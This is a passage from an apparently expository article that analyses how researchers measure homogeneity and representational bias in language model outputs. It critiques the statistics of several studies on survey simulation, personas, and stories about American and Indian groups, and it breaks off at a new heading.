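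A cruder measure, the variation ratio, is 1 minus the share of the most common answer. It is 0.40 for the batch split six, two and two, and would still be 0.40 if the four minority answers were all different. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) applied it to survey answers that language models gave in the role of demographic subgroups. On a question about abortion, GPT-4's ratio was below 0.05 for 80% of the subgroups, so more than 95% of its answers for each of those subgroups were the same. Scores that low can't differ much between groups, and any other counting measure would have the same problem with such data.

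All these formulas depend on what counts as the same answer. If two of the ten answers were "the park" rather than "café", exact matching would still count three different answers and give a probability of differentiation of 0.56. A person would merge "park" and "the park", and the figure would fall to 0.32. Exact matching also ignores how similar two different answers are, so it treats "doctor" and "physician" as just as different as "doctor" and "burglar". It is useless for whole stories, because hardly any two are identical and every group would score close to 1.

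### The GPT-4 experiment

Lee and Lai asked GPT-4 to complete sentences with a single word or expression. The sentences covered 18 everyday situations, and each included a first name that signaled the person's group. Each group had 15 names with 50 completions per name, for a total of 750 completions per situation. They compared African, Asian and Hispanic Americans with White Americans, and women with men, making four comparisons per situation and 72 in all.

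GPT-4's completions about White Americans were not more varied in most of the situations, which they should have been if GPT-4 had the bias that the embeddings suggested. In their main text, Lee and Lai report that completions about White Americans were less varied than those about African Americans in 8 situations and more varied in 10, with no overall difference. Their appendix tables give these two counts the other way round. The main text also reverses the tables' counts for Asian Americans. In the tables, completions about White Americans were more varied than those about Asian Americans in 10 situations and less varied in 8.

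The slip hardly matters for the main conclusion, because both splits are close to even. Eighteen tosses of a fair coin would split 10 to 8 or more unevenly about 81% of the time. Lee and Lai concluded that the bias is "brittle", meaning it changes with the situation and the prompt, and that earlier findings may have come from the encoders.

### A thousand resamples

The claim of brittleness requires real differences that run in opposite directions in different situations, which an even split alone does not establish. The paper's statistics greatly overstate the evidence for such differences. One reported difference between two groups has an effect size of *d* = 2.54 and a *t* value of 56.84. Normally, *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread among individual observations, and psychologists call 0.8 large. A value of 2.54 would mean that the two groups barely overlap.

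But a group's completions in a situation give only one probability of differentiation, and a single value has no spread. Lee and Lai generated more values by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new batch at random from the existing completions, allowing repeats, and recalculating the measure. They did this 1,000 times. The spread of the resulting values estimates the standard error of the original figure, which is a sound way to find a margin of error. Their mistake was to run a *t*-test comparing the 1,000 values for one group with the 1,000 for another, as though each were a new measurement.

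The published numbers show that this happened. For two groups of *n* observations each, *t* = *d*√(*n*/2). With *n* = 1,000, a *d* of 2.54 gives a *t* of 56.8, which matches the reported value apart from rounding. The paper's degrees of freedom also fit this explanation. With 10,000 resamples, *t* would have been about 180, even with no new completions from GPT-4.

The values of *d* are therefore in units of one group's standard error. A difference between two groups with equal errors has a standard error √2 times as large, so the proper test statistic is

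*z* = *d* / √2 = 2.54 / 1.41 = 1.80.

A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The underlying gap may also be small. For 750 completions split 60%, 20% and 20%, the standard error of the probability of differentiation is about 0.014. A *d* of 2.54 would then mean a gap of less than 0.04, such as 0.56 for one group and just under 0.60 for the other.

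With 1,000 resamples per group, the faulty test counts any *d* above 0.09 as significant, although chance alone usually produces a much larger one. Even if GPT-4 treated every group identically, about 95% of the comparisons would come out as significant, roughly half in each direction, and the results would look just like a volatile bias.

A correct test at the 5% level, however, requires a *d* above 2.77 or below −2.77, and 20 of the 72 comparisons pass it, where chance would produce three or four. GPT-4 probably did give more varied answers about some groups in some situations, but in far fewer cases than the paper implies.

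Even 20 may be too many if the bootstrap drew single completions rather than whole names. Its standard errors would then account for random variation in what GPT-4 wrote but not in which names the researchers picked, even though one unusual name contributes 50 completions to its group. To test whether a difference would hold for other names, a researcher should resample the fifteen names and keep each name's completions together.

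### Four follow-ups

Lee and Lai then changed the experiment in four ways. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, replaced the names with group labels, changed one word in the prompts, and tried more general prompts. For three of these changes, they report how many of the original 72 results reappeared.

| Change | Results that replicated, as reported | With corrected margins of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | 1 of 72 | Still mostly mismatches |
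| Group labels instead of names | 1 of 72 | Still mostly mismatches |
| One word in the prompt | 7 of 72 | About 57 of 72 |

The reported counts are too low to be counts of matching directions, since chance alone would produce about 36 matches in 72 cases. To count as a replication, a result evidently also had to be nearly the same size as the original. The margins for that comparison were far too narrow, for the same reason that the *t* values were too large. Under those margins, an exact repeat of the experiment, with the same model and prompts, would have replicated only four or five of the 72 results, so a count of seven is no evidence that changing a word had any effect.

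The corrected figure of 57 is approximate because it comes from rounded numbers in the paper's tables. It is still below the roughly 68 expected with 95% margins if the word made no difference. Changing a word may have altered some results, but most stayed the same. For GPT-3.5 and the group labels, the corrected entries are based on spot checks of the tables, not a full recount, and the mismatches remain. It is therefore more accurate to say that the pattern depends on the model and on how the prompt signals a group than to say that even a single word overturns the bias.

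### Names against labels

One reason names and labels give different results is that fifteen names are fifteen different prompts. Suppose a model always completes a sentence with "piano" for Emily, "tennis" for Claire, and a different answer for each of the other thirteen names. Its answers for any one name have no variety, but the pooled answers for the group have a probability of differentiation of 0.93. A single label such as "a White American woman" removes the variety between names and leaves only the variety from repeating one prompt. Reporting the variety between names separately from the variety within each name would show how much of a group's apparent variety comes from the researcher's list of names.

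Names also signal more than race and gender. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, and collected 300,000 responses. Gender affected the choice most, followed by the age associated with a name, its popularity and then race. The effects also varied strongly with the sentence. The experiment measured which name a model prefers, not how varied its answers about a person are, but the same associations could affect comparisons of variety. If the African American names on a list are rarer than the White names, or associated with younger people, a difference in variety may reflect rarity or age rather than race. Identity labels avoid this problem but state the identity outright.

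### Lexical diversity within one description

Other researchers count words instead of whole answers. The simplest measure of lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In *When AI Writes Personas*, Sethi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) applied this ratio and ten related measures to 600 machine-written personas, short descriptions of imaginary users that designers consult when planning a product. They first deleted names and common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to their basic forms, so "driving" became "drive".

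For example, the ratio is 0.59 for the persona of a 49-year-old farmer who drinks, mainly because the word "farm" recurs. It is 0.82 for the persona of a 22-year-old student who becomes addicted to opioids.

Sethi and colleagues mention 600 personas, five models and three demographic attributes in their summary, but they tested for demographic differences in only 450 personas, all from GPT-4o. They used the other 150, thirty from each of five models, to compare the models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the most varied vocabulary. Among the 450, neither gender nor country predicted any of the eleven measures. Older personas scored slightly lower on two measures, the root and corrected type-token ratios, a relationship the paper describes as extremely weak.

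Many of the eleven measures overlap. If a text has *N* words, of which *V* are different, the root ratio is *V*/√*N* and the corrected ratio is *V*/√(2*N*). The first is always 1.41 times the second, so the two results for age are one result. Five more measures depend only on *V* and *N*. Simpson's *D* is the chance that two words drawn from a description are the same, the reverse of the probability of differentiation, applied to words. It averaged 0.006. Yule's *K*, which averaged 63, is almost the same quantity multiplied by 10,000.

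The age result may also be stronger than the paper suggests. The root ratio fell by 0.0141 for each unit of age. If the unit was a year, a 70-year-old persona would score about 0.7 lower than a 20-year-old, which is close to the whole sample's standard deviation of 0.76. Still, with at least 33 combinations of measure and attribute, one or two should pass a 5% test by chance. Text length could also explain the result, because the root ratio tends to rise with length and the researchers set no word limit for the 450 personas.

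A bigger problem is that all eleven measures capture only the variety of words within a single description. Suppose GPT-4o had written the same richly worded biography for every Mexican persona and a new one for every Canadian. The Mexican biography could have a high type-token ratio each time, and the analysis would find no difference between the countries. The study therefore provides almost no evidence for or against homogeneity bias. Sethi and colleagues caution that their result does not show an absence of bias.

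### Word variety across a batch

Word counts can measure within-group diversity if researchers apply them to a whole batch of texts. One method, distinct-*n*, pools the texts and divides the number of different *n*-word sequences by the total number. Another, self-BLEU, measures how many short word sequences each text shares with the others. Neither needs an encoder, but both can rate a batch as diverse when its texts express the same content in different words.

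Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested this by asking crowd workers to write sets of replies with either varied or similar content, and encouraging them to vary their wording in both cases. One prompt was the question "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?" A varied set included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" In a set with similar content, every reply meant "not much", as in "It was pretty dull" and "Blah, you didn't miss anything". Distinct-*n* largely failed to separate the two types of set. Measures based on neural networks did better, and human raters did much better than either.

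Word counts remain a weak measure of variety, despite more recent encoders. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared twelve measures on sets of sentences that had to use the same few words. In one set, a couple take their dog to the park in one sentence and leave it at home in another. A second set repeats the walk with the dog in slightly different wording. On a version of self-BLEU where higher means more varied, the repetitive set scored 0.593 and the first set 0.486. Sentences whose words the researchers had shuffled into nonsense also scored high on word-based measures.

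The embedding-based measures got such cases right more often. One of them, the Vendi score, combines entropy with the similarity of each pair of texts. If every pair either matches completely or has nothing in common, the basic version of the score equals the effective number of answers, so the batch of six, two and two would score 2.6. With embeddings, two texts can count as partly the same. A version that gives more weight to rare items counted the four sentences in the more varied dog-walking set as 2.7 different sentences and the four in the repetitive set as 1.9.

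These comparisons are good evidence for using embeddings as a general measure of content, though Zhang and colleagues took most of their ratings from GPT-4o, which agreed with human judges about 81% of the time. The comparisons do not address Lee and Lai's objection, because the test sentences were about dogs and parks. An encoder that handles those well could still understate the differences between stories about Asian women. To test for this, researchers would need sets of texts about different groups with a known and equal amount of variety.

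### What each kind of measure misses

The three kinds of measure fail in different circumstances, so disagreement between them can be informative. The table shows the likely interpretation in four cases.

| Texts about one group | Word overlap | Exact answer counts | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same idea in new words | Too varied | Too varied | Usually about right |
| Different events in nearly the same words | Too uniform | Varied | Often too uniform |
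| Answers that differ only in spelling or an article | Slightly too varied | Too varied | Usually about right |
| Varied content about a group the encoder represents poorly | Little affected | Unaffected | Possibly too uniform |

If embeddings show less variety for one group than for another but word overlap does not, the model may be expressing similar content about that group in different words, or the encoder may be biased. If both measures show the gap, encoder bias is a less likely explanation. Lutz and colleagues found some agreement between embeddings and vocabulary. The self-descriptions for Hispanic and Middle Eastern people had less varied embeddings and also contained more "marked words", which statistically distinguish one group's texts from those of a comparison group. This support is indirect, because a distinctive vocabulary can still describe many kinds of people.

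The ChatGPT and GPT-4 experiments are harder to compare because they differed in more than the measure. The first used thirty-word texts, group labels and GPT-3.5, while the second used single expressions, names and GPT-4. Follow-ups to the second tried labels and GPT-3.5, but a one-word answer has no room for a plot. A model might choose equally varied places for an Asian and a White character to spend an evening, yet write about disappointed parents in every story with an Asian character, and counting the places would miss that repetition. The GPT-4 results therefore cast doubt on the idea that the bias appears everywhere, but they do not show that encoders created the gap in the stories.

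Applying several measures to the same stories would separate these possibilities better. A reader or another language model could sort the stories by plot, and the probability of differentiation would then measure how varied the plots are. This method doesn't use cosines, but it still depends on judgment. Broad categories hide differences, and a sorter with the same stereotypes as an encoder might lump one group's plots together more readily than another's. To reduce that risk, researchers could remove names and identity words, mix the groups' stories, and have the sorter use one set of categories for all of them. Human sorters would need a manageable procedure, since Tevet and Berant found that raters struggle to judge the variety of more than ten responses at once.

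## Comparing models with the real diversity of groups

Real groups can differ in how varied they are, as the judges and workers seemed to in the experiment by Guinote and colleagues. So if a model's texts about one group are more varied than its texts about another, researchers can't tell from that difference which portrayal is wrong. They need data on real people, which they usually get from a survey. They ask the same questions of people and of a model speaking as those people, then compare how varied the answers are.

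The table shows why the standard matters, using the probability of differentiation for two invented groups.

| Source of the answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Faithful model | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Halving model | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Leveling model | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The faithful model makes no error, while the leveling model removes half of group A's variety and only a quarter of group B's. Anyone who saw only the models' answers would wrongly conclude that the faithful model portrays group B as too uniform and would find nothing wrong with the leveling model.

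A model whose outputs are less varied than real people for every group shows homogeneity bias only if it reduces variety more for some groups than for others. "More" can mean a larger proportion or a larger absolute difference, and the two can lead to different conclusions. The halving model, for example, removes half the variety from both groups, but this is 0.30 for group A and 0.20 for group B. Researchers should therefore decide whether to compare proportions or differences before they see the results.

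### Written answers from 3,200 people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected human answers for this purpose in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, recruiting 3,200 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. For each of 16 American identities, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, along with combinations such as "Black woman".

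Participants wrote a few sentences about what it is like to be, for example, a woman in American society today, and about political topics such as immigration. Some also reworded complaints in a positive way or judged whether messages were offensive. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked the same questions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two small open models, Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. They told each model to speak from the perspective of a given identity and collected 100 answers per question.

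After deleting identity words, they measured variety in four ways:

- the share of an answer's words and two-word phrases that appear in fewer than 5% of the group's other answers
- the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings
- the total variance of the embeddings, which reflects how far they lie from their mean
- the number of categories, out of five, that occur at least once among the 100 answers (for political questions, the categories run from conservative to liberal)

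All four models gave less varied answers than people on every question, by nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five categories. When speaking as a nonbinary person, the models often described the same difficulty, that other people ignore their pronouns. One human participant instead called the subject "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they". *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that simulated respondents still agreed with each other more than people did, so the general lack of variety has persisted beyond these four models.

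The four measures may provide only three separate pieces of evidence, because many sentence encoders produce embeddings of length 1, for which the average cosine distance and the total variance are exactly equal. The category count is also crude. A group with 96 identical answers and one answer in each of the other four categories scores five out of five, the same as a group split evenly.

Wang and colleagues compared the models with people one identity at a time and did not test whether the shortfall was larger for some identities. They argue from history that flattening does more harm to marginalized groups, because other people have long portrayed those groups as one-dimensional. An equal loss of variety across groups could well do unequal harm, but it would not be homogeneity bias. A test for the bias would subtract one group's shortfall from another's. This combines four uncertain estimates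 instead of two, so it needs about twice as many answers for the same precision.

Such a comparison would also need human samples of equal quality. One of the researchers read some of the answers about life in America and judged that 7 of 100 Millennials, 5 of 100 men, 2 of 100 nonbinary people and none of 100 women had probably used a language model to write them. Machine-written answers would tend to make the human samples less varied, more so for men than for women. The samples also differed in age, with 81 of the 100 nonbinary participants under 35, compared with 49 of the 100 Black men. A young sample may hold a narrower range of views than the whole group. Participants also sorted their own answers into the five categories, while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers, so part of the gap in that measure could come from the sorting.

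### Near-unanimous subgroups

An existing survey offers far more respondents. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* used the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of voting-age citizens. The researchers divided 6,475 respondents by sex, race, education and religion into 395 subgroups, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. They gave each subgroup's description to a model and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, which avoids sampling hundreds of replies.

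The table shows the share of subgroups with a variation ratio below 0.05, meaning that one answer made up more than 95% of the total. The Llama names include each model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Source of the answers | Abortion | Unauthorized immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.8 | Close to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | Close to 1 |
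| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.4 | Close to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | Lower than the other models |

The share of American subgroups that appear to agree about abortion, two-fifths, is surprisingly high partly because the subgroups are small, with an average of 16 respondents. A subgroup of one person is always unanimous, and two or three people often agree by chance. In the study's data, two answers from the same subgroup match 70% of the time if every subgroup counts equally, but 44% of the time if subgroups are weighted by their share of the population. The probability of differentiation is therefore 0.30 with equal weights and 0.56 with population weights.

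With so few people, the self-pairs noticeably lower the probability of differentiation. In a random sample of *n* people, they reduce it on average to (1 - 1/*n*) times its true value, which is 80% for five respondents and 50% for two. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects this, except in a subgroup of one, which has no other pairs.

This distortion could hide homogeneity bias because it makes real people look more uniform than they are, especially in groups with few respondents. The survey included 4,936 White respondents but only 362 Black respondents and 46 Muslims. If a model understated the diversity of Muslims more than that of Protestants, its answers for Muslims might still appear to match the survey. GPT-4's excess uniformity is probably larger than the comparison of 0.8 with 0.4 suggests, and the two smaller Llama models may match the survey on abortion only because the survey figure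 is inflated.

A group can also vary even if each of its subgroups is uniform. If GPT-4 gave one answer for every Catholic woman and another for every atheist woman, its answers for women would still vary. Adding religion to the descriptions changed GPT-4's most common answer on abortion from always allowing it to allowing it only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. GPT-4's answers for subgroups did not add up to its answers for the whole group, although in a real survey they necessarily do.

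The researchers suggest that models are uniform because their training rewards correct guesses. Suppose a share *p*ᵢ of a group holds opinion *i*, and a model gives that opinion with probability *q*ᵢ. The chance that the model matches a random member is

Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ,

which can never exceed the share of the most common opinion. If 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no, a model that always says yes matches 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the real split matches only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). Any benchmark that counts matches will therefore prefer the flatter model.

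The argument is weaker as an account of how models learn. In initial training, a language model's loss on each token is -log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, 60% and 40% in the example. The same objection applies to Wang and colleagues, who also blame this kind of loss for flattening. Later training, which rewards the answers that people prefer, is a more likely reason for a model to favor the most common answer.

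### The pull toward a group's average

A model might also replace individuals with a typical member of their group. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status of each of 1,000 respondents, and had the models answer 55 of the survey's questions for that person.

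Let *h*ᵤ be the list of person *u*'s real answers, *s*ᵤ the model's answers for that person, and *c* the median answer to each question among people in the same group, such as the same age band. The homogenization rate is the share of people for whom the model's answers lie closer to the group's median than the person's own answers do:

HR = (1/*N*) Σᵤ **1**(|*s*ᵤ - *c*| < |*h*ᵤ - *c*|).

Here *N* is the number of people, the bars denote straight-line distance, and **1** counts each person who meets the condition. Zhong and colleagues also computed a variance ratio, the standard deviation of the model's answers within a group divided by that of the human answers. A third measure, bias amplification, is the distance between groups in the model's answers divided by the distance in the survey. All figures below are averages over the six attributes.

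| Model | Homogenization rate | Variance ratio | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| QwQ-32B | 67% | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81% | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 0.57 | 1.46 |

Zhong and colleagues compare the homogenization rates with 50%, which is roughly the rate they found when they replaced the model's answers with those of another group member. The rate should be about 50% in that case because two people drawn from the same group are equally likely to be the one closer to its center.

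A rate above 50% doesn't show that the model is using the group. If a model gave everyone on Earth the same moderate answers, those answers would lie closer to most groups' medians than most people's own answers do. The researchers therefore ran a permutation test. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, so that "young" and "old" became random collections of people, and recalculated the rate each time. They then computed

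*z* = (observed rate - mean shuffled rate) / standard deviation of the shuffled rates.

For five of the seven models, the observed rate exceeded at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes, with average *z* values from 4.7 to 8.1. This is good evidence that the profiles moved those models' answers toward the right groups. But a large *z* can come from a small effect, so the groups may not explain most of the homogenization. If GPT-5.1's shuffled rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, which is typical for a percentage based on 1,000 independent people, its *z* of 5.4 would mean a difference of about 7 points. The other 74 points would be there whichever group a person belonged to. Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of 69% even though it passed the test on only three attributes, with an average *z* of 1.7.

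A pull toward the average can also be correct. When only a person's profile is known, guessing the mean answer for people with that profile minimizes the expected squared error. If the six attributes explained a tenth of the variation in people's answers, the standard deviation of these guesses would be about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) times that of the real answers. GPT-5.1's ratio of 0.55 would then be too high for predicting individuals' answers, but too low for simulating a population. A study of homogeneity should ask for a population, for instance by drawing many answers for each profile, because a ratio of 1 is the right target only when simulating a population.

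The homogenization rate also mixes two kinds of error. For a single question, the average squared distance between a model's answers and the group's center is

(mean of the model's answers - *c*)² + variance of the model's answers.

Answers that cluster tightly around the wrong point can therefore look less homogenized than answers that cluster around the right one. Llama 3.1 8B had by far the lowest rate, 28%, but its answers had only 58% of the human spread. When a short conversation replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, while its spread rose only from 55% to 69% of the human level. The average change in distance, however, shows a pull toward the center for all seven models in both conditions. The variance ratio measures flatness more directly, and it was below 1 for every model except QwQ-32B when the models had profiles.

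Zhong and colleagues establish flattening and some stereotyping by group. But they report averages over whole attributes, so their results cannot show whether working-class people lost more variety than upper-class people, or immigrants more than people born in the country.

### Errors in a group's average answer

On a scale from 1 to 10, a group's answers might have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A model that gives the group a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2 gets the average opinion wrong but the spread of answers right. A model that gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets the average right but greatly understates how much the group's members disagree. Much of the recent research on simulated surveys concerns the mean, so it doesn't provide direct evidence about homogeneity bias.

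*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven subjects, including health, crime and politics. The models answered as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than a simple rule that gives every group the survey's overall average. Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

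A model can predict correctly which group is more likely to hold a view and still be less accurate than this rule. Suppose 40% of one group and 60% of another support a policy. The rule gives 50% for both and is wrong by 10 points each time. A model that gives 25% and 75% has the difference in the right direction but exaggerates it, so it is wrong by 15 points each time. Other models may do worse than the rule because their answers barely change from group to group. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that a baseline with no demographic information matched or beat the models in 157 of 164 test combinations, and that the models rarely recovered how groups differ.

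*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) helps to rule out the possibility that scores of this kind simply favor the most common answer. The four models it tested predicted individual answers no better than a lookup based on demographics in one American survey, and 14 to 22 percentage points worse on the World Values Survey. They also did worse than the lookup under scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities rather than a single best guess.

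Models do better when they estimate percentages. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly estimated the direction of 79% to 83% of 382 real group differences, with estimates equal to the national figure counted as half right. On average, about 6% of a group's answers would have had to change for the estimated distribution to match the real one, which makes severe flattening unlikely. A model may thus have fairly good information about how a group's members disagree and still give nearly the same answer each time it speaks as one of them.

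Researchers disagree about whether models understate or exaggerate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models preserved differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religions and ethnic origins. Ratto found almost the opposite on some questions, where models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. Smith's Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reported exaggerated differences between subgroups, but also some answers that nearly all simulated respondents gave. These findings probably conflict largely because, as Ratto found, the direction of the error depends on the topic and models differ from one another.

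These distances between groups do not measure the variety within them. Even the lower accuracy for disadvantaged groups could arise without the model treating them differently. If a model gives every group nearly the same answer, its error will be largest for the groups farthest from that answer.

Wang and colleagues found another error of position, in which models often answer more like outsiders imitating a group than like its members. They tested four models on the question about life in America, using six measures, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on not being able to see the crowds at the border. A model could make that mistake in many different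 ways, so it is a separate problem from repetition.

### Limits of human baselines

When a survey question has few options, a group's average and its spread are closely linked. If the only answers are yes and no, the share of yes answers determines both. If 60% of a group says yes and a model puts the figure at 90%, the probability of differentiation falls from 0.48 to 0.18. If the model puts it at 40%, the majority answer changes from yes to no, but the probability of differentiation stays at 0.48. Researchers need questions with more options, or written answers, to separate errors in the average from errors in the spread.

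Multiple-choice answers also leave out most of what makes people different. Two women may both want abortion to be legal, one because of her own experience and the other because she distrusts the government, but a survey records the same answer for both. A model that matched the survey's proportions but always gave an answer for the same reason would pass the comparison. People also misread questions and click carelessly, which adds variety that a faithful simulation should not copy. If carelessness is more common in some groups, the model will appear to flatten those groups more.

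No equivalent survey baseline exists for how varied fiction should be, including the thirty-word stories in the ChatGPT experiment. Researchers could compare countable details, such as the characters' jobs, with census figures. But stories usually need a conflict, so a writer may give most characters some hardship without implying that hardship is equally common in real life.

Human writers could supply a partial standard if they wrote stories from the same prompts. This would show whether a model is more repetitive than people are, but not whether its stories vary less than the lives of the group's real members. Human writers may themselves tell more uniform stories about groups they know less well. Researchers could adapt the design that Wang and colleagues used for opinions by having members of a group and outsiders each write a hundred stories about that group. They could then see whether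 the model's range was closer to that of people writing about their own group or about someone else's.

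## What models write when the prompt states no identity

People who ask a model for a story about a nurse rarely specify the nurse's gender, race or age. The model usually gives the nurse an identity anyway, through a name, a pronoun or a family custom. This default is better described as a set of proportions than as a fixed choice, since a hundred runs of one prompt might produce 90 female nurses and 10 male ones. These proportions describe diversity across groups, not how much the 90 women resemble one another.

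### Half a million American stories

For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. They ran 100 prompts about school, work and personal relationships 1,000 times on each model. The prompts called the characters "American" and gave no race, gender or sexual orientation. Half of the prompts involved no difference in power, such as a story about a student who excels in science class. In the other half, one character had more power than another, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one.

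The researchers inferred gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "sister". For race, they had little evidence besides first names. They calculated the share of people with each name who belong to each racial group, using Florida voter records that give the names and self-reported race of 27 million people. About 88% of Johns are White, so each John in a story counted as 0.88 of a White character, and other groups shared the remaining 0.12. The researchers used names from Wikipedia for two groups that the voter records don't separate, Middle Eastern or North African people and Pacific Islanders.

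The first measure, the representation ratio, is a group's share of the characters divided by its share of the US population, so a ratio of 1 means proportional representation. In the stories without a power difference, 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and subject, compared with about 59% of the population. The median ratio for White characters ranged from 1.25 in school stories to 1.34 in work stories. For the other racial groups, it ranged from 0.22 (Middle Eastern or North African) to 0.66 (Pacific Islander). Women were slightly overrepresented, while characters with nonbinary pronouns appeared at a tenth of their population share.

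Counting characters in fractions distorts two of the ratios. White people make up 64% of the Florida records, so a model that drew names from them at random would have a ratio of about 1.08 for White characters, which accounts for only a small part of the excess. The ratio of 0.66 for Pacific Islanders is more misleading. Hardly any name in the stories had more than a 24% chance of belonging to a Pacific Islander, so the ratio is a sum of small fractions of characters whom most readers would assume belong to another group.

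The second measure, the subordination ratio, is a group's share of the characters in the weaker role divided by its share in the stronger role. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the school stories.

| Name | No power difference | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
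| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Maria was 37 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star. But the pattern varied with the setting. Asian women had a ratio of 0.45 at school, meaning they were more often the stars, but 3.75 at work. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school.

Shieh and colleagues' summary says that the models were "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters, but the omission results are much smaller than that. A ratio of 0.22 means that a group appears about a fifth as often as expected from its population share, and the lowest median ratio, 0.04 for couples in which both partners are nonbinary, means one twenty-fifth. The huge figures come from the subordination of distinctive names, such as a ratio of 1,309 for Hispanic male names in Claude 2.0's school stories. The direction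 of this effect is clear, but its size is very unstable because the ratio becomes very large when almost nobody with those names has the stronger role. Juan's ratio is 184, for example, but twelve more star students called Juan would cut it in half.

### Caste and religion in stories about India

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) looked for defaults in religion and caste rather than in American racial categories. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The basic prompt asked for a 500-word story about, for example, a wedding ritual in Rajasthan. Half the prompts also asked the model to mention the main participants' caste where relevant. The researchers inferred religion from the rites, gods and places of worship in each story and looked up the castes in government lists, which name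 three disadvantaged categories. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes.

With the basic prompt, General castes always exceeded their share of the state's population. In birth stories, the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, it ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. Hindus were overrepresented in every state and for every ritual, while Muslims, who make up 14% of India's population, were nearly absent.

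Seth and colleagues then gently asked GPT-4 for more variety by showing it the stories it had already written and requesting "another" or "a different" one. When they asked for "another" birth story, the share of General castes fell below their population share in Rajasthan and Odisha but stayed far above it in Uttar Pradesh. The mix of religions barely changed except in Odisha, where more stories described tribal rituals. In many of these, GPT-4 described the people only as "tribal" without naming a tribe, and about 18% of the caste names in the Odisha stories were invented.

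The results for these two requests are less certain than those for the basic prompt, which GPT-4 answered in a hundred separate runs. Here GPT-4 could see its earlier stories, so the hundred stories form a single chain in which each depends on those before it, but the significance test assumes they are independent. One unusual story near the start could have influenced the rest, which might explain why the same word had opposite effects in different states. Ten separate chains of ten stories would have shown how much the results depend on chance differences in the early stories.

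In GPT-4's wedding stories, couples married across caste categories far more often than Indians do. The rate was close to the probability of differentiation, which is the rate expected if the bride's and groom's castes were chosen independently according to each category's share of the population. Real couples don't match at random, because families often insist on a partner of the same caste. Seth and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was putting different labels into one story template. If so, the stories could include many castes and still be nearly identical otherwise.

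### Talking animals

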